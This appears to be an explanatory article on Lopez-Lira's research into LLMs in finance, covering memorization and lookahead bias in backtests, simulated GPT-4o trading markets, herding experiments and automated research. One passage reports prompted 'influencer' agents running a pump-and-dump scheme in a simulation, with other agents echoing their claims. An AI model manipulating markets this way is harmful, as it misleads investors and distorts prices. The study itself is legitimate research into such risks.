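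They tried to get around this by having GPT-4o reduce each headline to one sentence about its economic effect, which they then masked. For seven prominent technology companies, GPT-4o used these sentences to predict the direction of the day's price move with 51–58% accuracy before the cutoff and 50–74% after it. The later results cover only 16 to 36 days per company, but they don't show the collapse one would expect if the earlier accuracy came from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues still reject the method because GPT-4o could identify some companies, including Apple in 46% of cases. They also hold that masking hasn't been proven to work just because the model fails to identify the company, so their standard is very hard to meet by testing alone.

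### Forgetting, waiting or starting again

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, could in principle remove its information about later events. But as with prompts, the information may remain in the model and only be kept out of its answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see one way around this problem, which is to inspect the model's internal computations and verify that the information is gone.

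Researchers also commonly report results for the training period and add a small post-cutoff sample as a check. If accuracy is similar in both, they conclude that memorization played no part. This check has little statistical power because the post-cutoff sample is small. With *n* forecasts after the cutoff and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 50 forecasts and 55% accuracy, that is 7 percentage points. If memorization had inflated the earlier accuracy by 10 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only about 41% of the time.

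With 1,000 forecasts, the same test would almost never miss it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore advise researchers to make the post-cutoff sample the main analysis if it is large enough to be informative. This is practical for daily stock news but much harder for GDP, which provides four observations a year.

The remaining option is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues endorse this, and several research groups have built such models. Cost is the main obstacle. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites a 2026 model with 4 billion parameters as an advance in scale, but the model is a tiny fraction of GPT-4's estimated size. In the ChatGPT paper, only GPT-4 did well on small stocks, so testing a small model without lookahead bias may reveal little about what a large one can do.

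### Measuring the contamination

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They focus on training leakage, which occurs when the texts a researcher studies were in the model's training data, and argue that economists can manage it through their choice of model and research design. Their framework starts from a guarantee about the model, and the researcher's conclusions hold for any LLM that satisfies it.

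Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider this too narrow, because a model that never saw the 2007 housing article could still interpret it in light of the crash. The two positions are close in practice, because a guarantee that training stopped before the test period would deal with both problems.

Gao and colleagues instead try to detect how much memorization affects a given set of forecasts. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with a December 2023 cutoff, only a company's name, ticker and a date. They asked whether the stock had gone up or down, and let it answer "unknown". The total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down" is its lookahead propensity. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares rose as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. For dates in 2024, the propensity was practically zero in all 7,806 cases.

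They then repeated Lopez-Lira and Tang's exercise on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, inside the training period, and estimated this regression:

*r* = *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*L* + *β*₃(*s* × *L*) + *ε*

Here *r* is the next day's return, *s* is the model's score for the headline (−1, 0 or 1) and *L* is the lookahead propensity. If memorization plays no part, the score should predict returns equally well at any level of *L*, and *β*₃ should be zero, but it was clearly positive. On average, a one-point increase in the score went with a 0.21% higher return, and a one-standard-deviation increase in *L* raised that effect by about a third.

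This is good evidence that memorization can inflate a backtest, though heavily covered events might both leave more traces in the training data and move prices more. Gao and colleagues found no such effect in 2024, but that is a weak check because *L* was near zero for every company and barely varied. The test also assumes that a bare question about a date captures what the model has stored, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues would call the result a lower bound. Even so, the test is useful to researchers who have only older data.

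Other recent work concerns macroeconomic forecasts. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) examines whether accuracy within the training period can be trusted. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids the problem by having LLMs estimate indicators before their official release. Chen and Pu's live test took a similar approach with stocks.

### Does the ChatGPT paper pass?

Lopez-Lira has since helped to set a broader standard, writing the position paper *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* with Kong, Lee and seven other colleagues (2026). The team reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 27% acknowledged lookahead bias and 1.2% discussed survivorship bias, the error of leaving out companies that failed or left the market. They also warn against persuasive explanations that the evidence doesn't support, training that rewards confident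 guesses, and results that ignore costs.

Kong and colleagues' checklist requires researchers to disclose the latest date in a model's training data, including any later fine-tuning, and to test the model only on periods after that date. The rule also covers documents the model retrieves, because web pages often keep their original date after someone edits them, and search engines rank old pages partly by how important they later became. A study that fails any requirement counts only as a stress test or proof of concept. Kong and colleagues accept that good historical data may be too expensive for small research groups, but say those groups should then make narrower claims.

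The ChatGPT paper guards well against memorization because its main analysis uses only news from after GPT-4's stated cutoff, a period that Gao and colleagues also describe as out-of-sample. The main doubt is whether the stated cutoff is accurate. Kong and colleagues warn that some models contain information about events after their official cutoffs, and that developers of closed models disclose little about later updates. If newer text did enter GPT-4's training data, it might well cover the months just after September 2021, when the strategy's Sharpe ratio was highest.

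However, most of the profit came from small companies, whose share prices GPT-4o remembered worst, which is evidence against memorization as the source of the profit. Asking the same version of GPT-4 for share prices from late 2021 would test this directly. *The Memorization Problem* recommends this kind of test for every study, but its own tests cover GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 instead.

In their 2026 checklist, Kong and colleagues want the main result to be returns after costs, with trades priced after the model has had time to produce its answer. The main returns in Lopez-Lira and Tang's paper are before costs, so under the checklist their trading results are a proof of concept rather than evidence for a usable trading strategy.

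## How does he think AI will change trading and financial research?

Since late 2024, Lopez-Lira has studied LLMs as agents that place orders and carry out research themselves, rather than as tools that score headlines for a person. He thinks they can already follow a trading strategy, but worries that many agents will react the same way to the same information.

### A stock market of GPT-4o agents

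In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with agents that run on GPT-4o. He noted that the question was already practical because the investment app Autopilot offered a portfolio based on ChatGPT.

A short instruction in the system message defines each agent. The speculator's instruction describes it only as "a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies". Value investors look for stocks priced below what their dividends justify, and momentum traders follow price trends. Market makers offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and earn the difference. All of these agents can use the same model and market data.

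Trading takes place in rounds because LLMs respond too slowly to trade continuously. In each round, an agent receives recent prices, dividend information, other traders' waiting orders and its own holdings. It returns an estimate of the stock's value, a forecast of the next price, its orders and its reasons. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept. Unfilled limit orders stay in an order book from one round to the next. The software shuffles the agents each round so that none always goes first.

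Each agent normally starts with $1,000,000 and 10,000 shares. Every round, the stock pays a dividend of either $2.40 or $0.40 with equal probability, so the expected dividend is $1.40. Cash earns 5% a round. If the market has no end date, the stock's value is the expected dividend divided by the interest rate:

*V* = E[*D*] / *r* = $1.40 / 0.05 = $28

At $28, a share pays an average of $1.40 a round, or 5%, the same rate as cash. In versions with a fixed end, agents receive $28 for each share after the last round, which keeps the value constant. One round before the end, for example, a share is worth ($1.40 + $28) / 1.05 = $28.

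In the paper's example, the speculator faces a price of $29. It correctly calculates the value as $28 and predicts that the price will stay around $29, but it offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. Other agents are already offering 4,400 shares at $29 and 1,000 at $29.50, and those would have to sell first. If the price stayed around $29, as the speculator predicts, its order would never trade. An offer just below $29 would go to the front of the queue.

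### Bubbles and losing strategies

Lopez-Lira discusses two 15-round simulations, each with two agents given default instructions, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. The stock was worth $28. Its price rose towards that value when it started at $14, but stayed far above it when it started at $56, and many agents kept valuing the stock well above $28. He concludes that under these conditions LLM agents correct underpricing better than overpricing.

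He describes the overpricing as a bubble, but he, not the agents, created it by setting the starting price at $56. The mix of agents may also explain part of the result, since both simulations included optimists and neither included pessimists. Overpricing doesn't always persist, either, as the price history in the speculator example shows a stock that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later. Running the same test with pessimists in place of optimists would help show whether the asymmetry comes from GPT-4o or from the instructions.

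The evidence that agents follow their instructions is stronger. Lopez-Lira varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the stock's value and kept everything else constant. Value investors tended to buy below that value and sell above it, while momentum traders paid more attention to recent price changes. Agents kept to their strategies even when they lost money. In November 2025, in slides for a talk also called *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, he wrote that "LLMs do not care about money, unless instructed to do so". A firm that uses such an agent therefore can't rely on a profit motive to correct a badly written prompt.

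The version on the slides adds short selling, borrowing and messages between agents. In one simulation, two "influencers" tried to manipulate the price of a stock, which started at its value of $28. They called the stock undervalued, and four agents instructed to follow the herd repeated the claim and bought. The price reached $30.80, 10% above that value, while a contrarian's warning had no effect. The influencers then called the stock overvalued, and the price fell. Two value investors profited by selling near the top.

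The simulation shows that a few prompts can produce a recognisable pump-and-dump scheme, in which traders talk up a stock in order to sell it. Lopez-Lira had assigned the agents their roles, so the result isn't evidence that LLMs would manipulate a market on their own initiative. The agents had to give a reason for each message, and one influencer wrote that it wanted to encourage selling and drive the price down. Lopez-Lira suggests that such records could help detect manipulation, though this would work only if agents kept writing down their real reasons.

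### When many traders use the same model

His broader warning is that AI agents may destabilise prices without intending to manipulate them. If many agents run on similar models and receive similar prompts, they may all buy or sell at once without coordinating. For example, if many funds had asked GPT-4 about the Cigna headline, most would have received the same NO and tried to sell Humana at the same opening.

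The simulations don't test this warning, because all the LLM agents ran on GPT-4o and Lopez-Lira doesn't compare them with a market of agents running on different models. The warning is a reasonable inference from how closely the agents follow their prompts, but he doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, studied a related risk called herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but their staff paper doesn't represent its official position. They repeated an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four LLMs from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

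In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. Traders act one at a time, and after each trade the price moves to the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader has a bad signal, it cancels out the first trader's good signal, so the next trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. With a good signal, the next trader should value it at about 84 and buy. In both cases, the trader should follow the signal rather than copy the previous trader. In another version, the price adjusts more slowly and copying can be profitable.

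The LLMs bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and traded against the crowd when they did. Hansen and Lee also tried telling the models when copying others would be profitable. The models then copied, but not readily.

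The models' behaviour was not purely logical, however. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the models gave very few rational responses.

Less herding could mean fewer bubbles, but it doesn't remove the danger Lopez-Lira describes. Hansen and Lee don't study what happens when many traders use similar models, which they leave to future research. In their experiment, each trader receives a separately drawn signal. But investors who ask the same LLM about the same headline get nearly the same signal, and if they all follow it, they will trade together without copying one another.

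LLMs may also be less independent when they read more realistic material. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested them on long analyst reports and found that their decisions agreed significantly more with the ratings when the reports included them. Some of these ratings were fake. Agreeing with a real rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because it can contain useful information, but a widely read report could still push many LLM-based systems in the same direction.

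### The models' own preferences

An LLM may also lean towards certain investments before it sees any evidence. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Lopez-Lira co-authored, tested six models on 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent good and bad news about each company, with every item stating that it would move the share price by 5%. The six models received equal amounts of good and bad news and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Since the evidence cancelled out, a consistent answer should reflect the model's existing bias for or against the company.

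They asked about each stock ten times, shuffled the order of the evidence, and calculated a preference score:

*π* = |buys − sells| / 10

Eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6. A model that answered at random would average about 0.25, because its ten answers would seldom split evenly.

In a separate test, they set an argument for momentum against a contrarian argument that the recent trend will reverse. They used each view to argue for buying as often as for selling. The last column of the table shows how much more often the contrarian argument won.

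| Model | Preference score, largest quarter of companies | Preference score, smallest quarter | Contrarian win rate minus momentum win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 (not significant) |

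Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, with a significant difference by size in four of the six. But the score ignores direction, so ten sells count the same as ten buys. These models are more consistent in their decisions about large companies, but they wouldn't necessarily buy more of them. That consistency fits the team's explanation that the training data contain more about well-known firms, and the finding in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o recalled large companies' share prices best.

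The highest-scoring sector was energy for Llama 4 Scout and Gemini, technology for DeepSeek and utilities for Qwen. Lee and colleagues tested each model's highest-scoring sector against its lowest, out of eleven. Picking the extremes makes a significant difference more likely to appear by chance, so the weaker sector results deserve some caution.

The contrarian result is easier to interpret because all six models chose the contrarian argument more often. The difference was significant for four of them, each from a different developer. Spreading trades across several companies' models may therefore produce less variety than expected. But contrarians sell after prices rise and buy after they fall, so this shared tendency would be more likely to dampen a bubble than to feed it.

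The models' preferences also tended to persist when the evidence was mixed. When Lee and colleagues presented only opposing evidence, the models changed their answers almost every time. They did so much less often when the prompt included some supporting evidence, even if most of the evidence opposed those answers. In the test of investment styles, most models changed their decisions less than 60% of the time when opposing arguments predicted a 15% price move and supporting ones predicted 5%.

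This could be a problem for an investment firm that wants an LLM to apply the firm's own view. However, the evidence was artificial, and the team acknowledges that the test doesn't suit reasoning models, which can just compare the percentages. Many newer models are reasoning models, so the test may reveal little about them.

### Benchmarks and general models

Lopez-Lira has also worked with computer scientists on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. His collaborators on the first, PIXIU, included Xie, Han and Lai, who had also worked together on *The Wall Street Neophyte*. PIXIU combines a benchmark with training examples and an LLM specialised in finance. In 2024, he and a much larger team produced FinBen, a broader financial benchmark. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which evaluates LLMs on market reactions and analyst forecasts, cites both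 benchmarks and the ChatGPT paper.

The British text-mining centre NaCTeM lists several related projects in its *Publikationen von Lopez-Lira, A*. *Dólares or Dollars?* (2024) compares financial LLMs in Spanish and English, and *MultiFinBen* (2025) covers several languages and types of input. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tests trading agents in live markets, where they cannot have memorized the outcome.

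PIXIU's specialised model differs from the approach in the ChatGPT paper, where Lopez-Lira and Tang argued that general models get better at forecasting returns as they grow. Lopez-Lira repeated the broader point in the November 2025 talk, writing on his slides that LLMs develop abilities nobody explicitly trained them for. His examples were coding and mathematical reasoning, followed by "Forecasting?" and "Trading?" with question marks. He was more cautious there than in the subtitle of his 2024 book for investors, *The Predictive Edge*, which promises to help readers outsmart the market with generative AI and ChatGPT. His research with Tang implies that any such advantage should shrink as more investors use the same tools.

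Lopez-Lira is enthusiastic about these tools, but in April 2025 he called for rigorous testing and validation of LLM trading systems before anyone uses them with real money. He presented his simulator as a tool for regulators as well as traders, because similar agents could create risks for the whole financial system. By November he was listing live trading, policy stress tests and the safe introduction of AI into markets among its possible applications. His proposals are about financial stability and don't include specific rules for regulators.

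### Automating the research itself

In 2026, Lopez-Lira turned to AI agents that do the work of a finance researcher. He gave an invited talk, *Autonomous Research for Finance and Economics* (2026), at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The *Author Index* of an online guide for researchers lists his ZeroPaper, an autonomous research system with a gallery of papers it has produced. It also lists his tool for stress-testing research ideas and his call for collaborators to test automated research in finance.

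Tang lists two related 2026 papers with Lopez-Lira and Sina Seyfi, whom Aalto University's *Department of Finance* describes as a doctoral researcher in asset pricing and machine learning. The first is *Automating Asset Pricing Research: An Agentic Search for the SDF*. The SDF, or stochastic discount factor, is a variable *M* that links the price *p* of any asset to its future payoff *x*:

*p* = E[*M* × *x*]

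*M* is high in bad times, when investors value extra money most, and low in good times. Suppose a recession and a boom are equally likely, and *M* is 1.2 in the recession and 0.7 in the boom. An asset that pays $100 only in the recession costs 0.5 × 1.2 × $100 = $60, while one that pays $100 only in the boom costs $35. Both pay $50 on average, so the boom asset earns a much higher average return as compensation for its risk. The Fama–French five-factor model is one attempt to approximate *M* with a few portfolios, and a search for the SDF is in effect a search for a better model of this kind.

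Other researchers have begun to define the field. *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) reserves the term for systems in which LLM agents complete at least one full research cycle. The agents must propose a hypothesis, make it testable and evaluate it on data, with no human performing any of those steps.

In Lopez-Lira's earlier work with Chen and Zimmermann, mined signals did about as well as published ones, which is somewhat encouraging for automated searches. But their mining procedure used no knowledge of later events, whereas an LLM may have learned from finance papers which factors worked. *Can LLMs Discover Novel Economic Theories?*, the second paper with Tang and Seyfi, is on the programme of the American Finance Association's 2027 meeting and faces the same problem. A theory that looks new may have been in the model's training data, perhaps in an obscure source or under another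 name.

*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* raises both this problem and the problem that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may erase the patterns a system has learned. As a solution, it proposes a real-time benchmark in which AI systems must explain how a stock moves around an earnings announcement using only the information available at that moment, including the announcement's text. Such a test would suit an automated search for asset-pricing models, although explaining a price move as it happens is a different task from predicting the next one.
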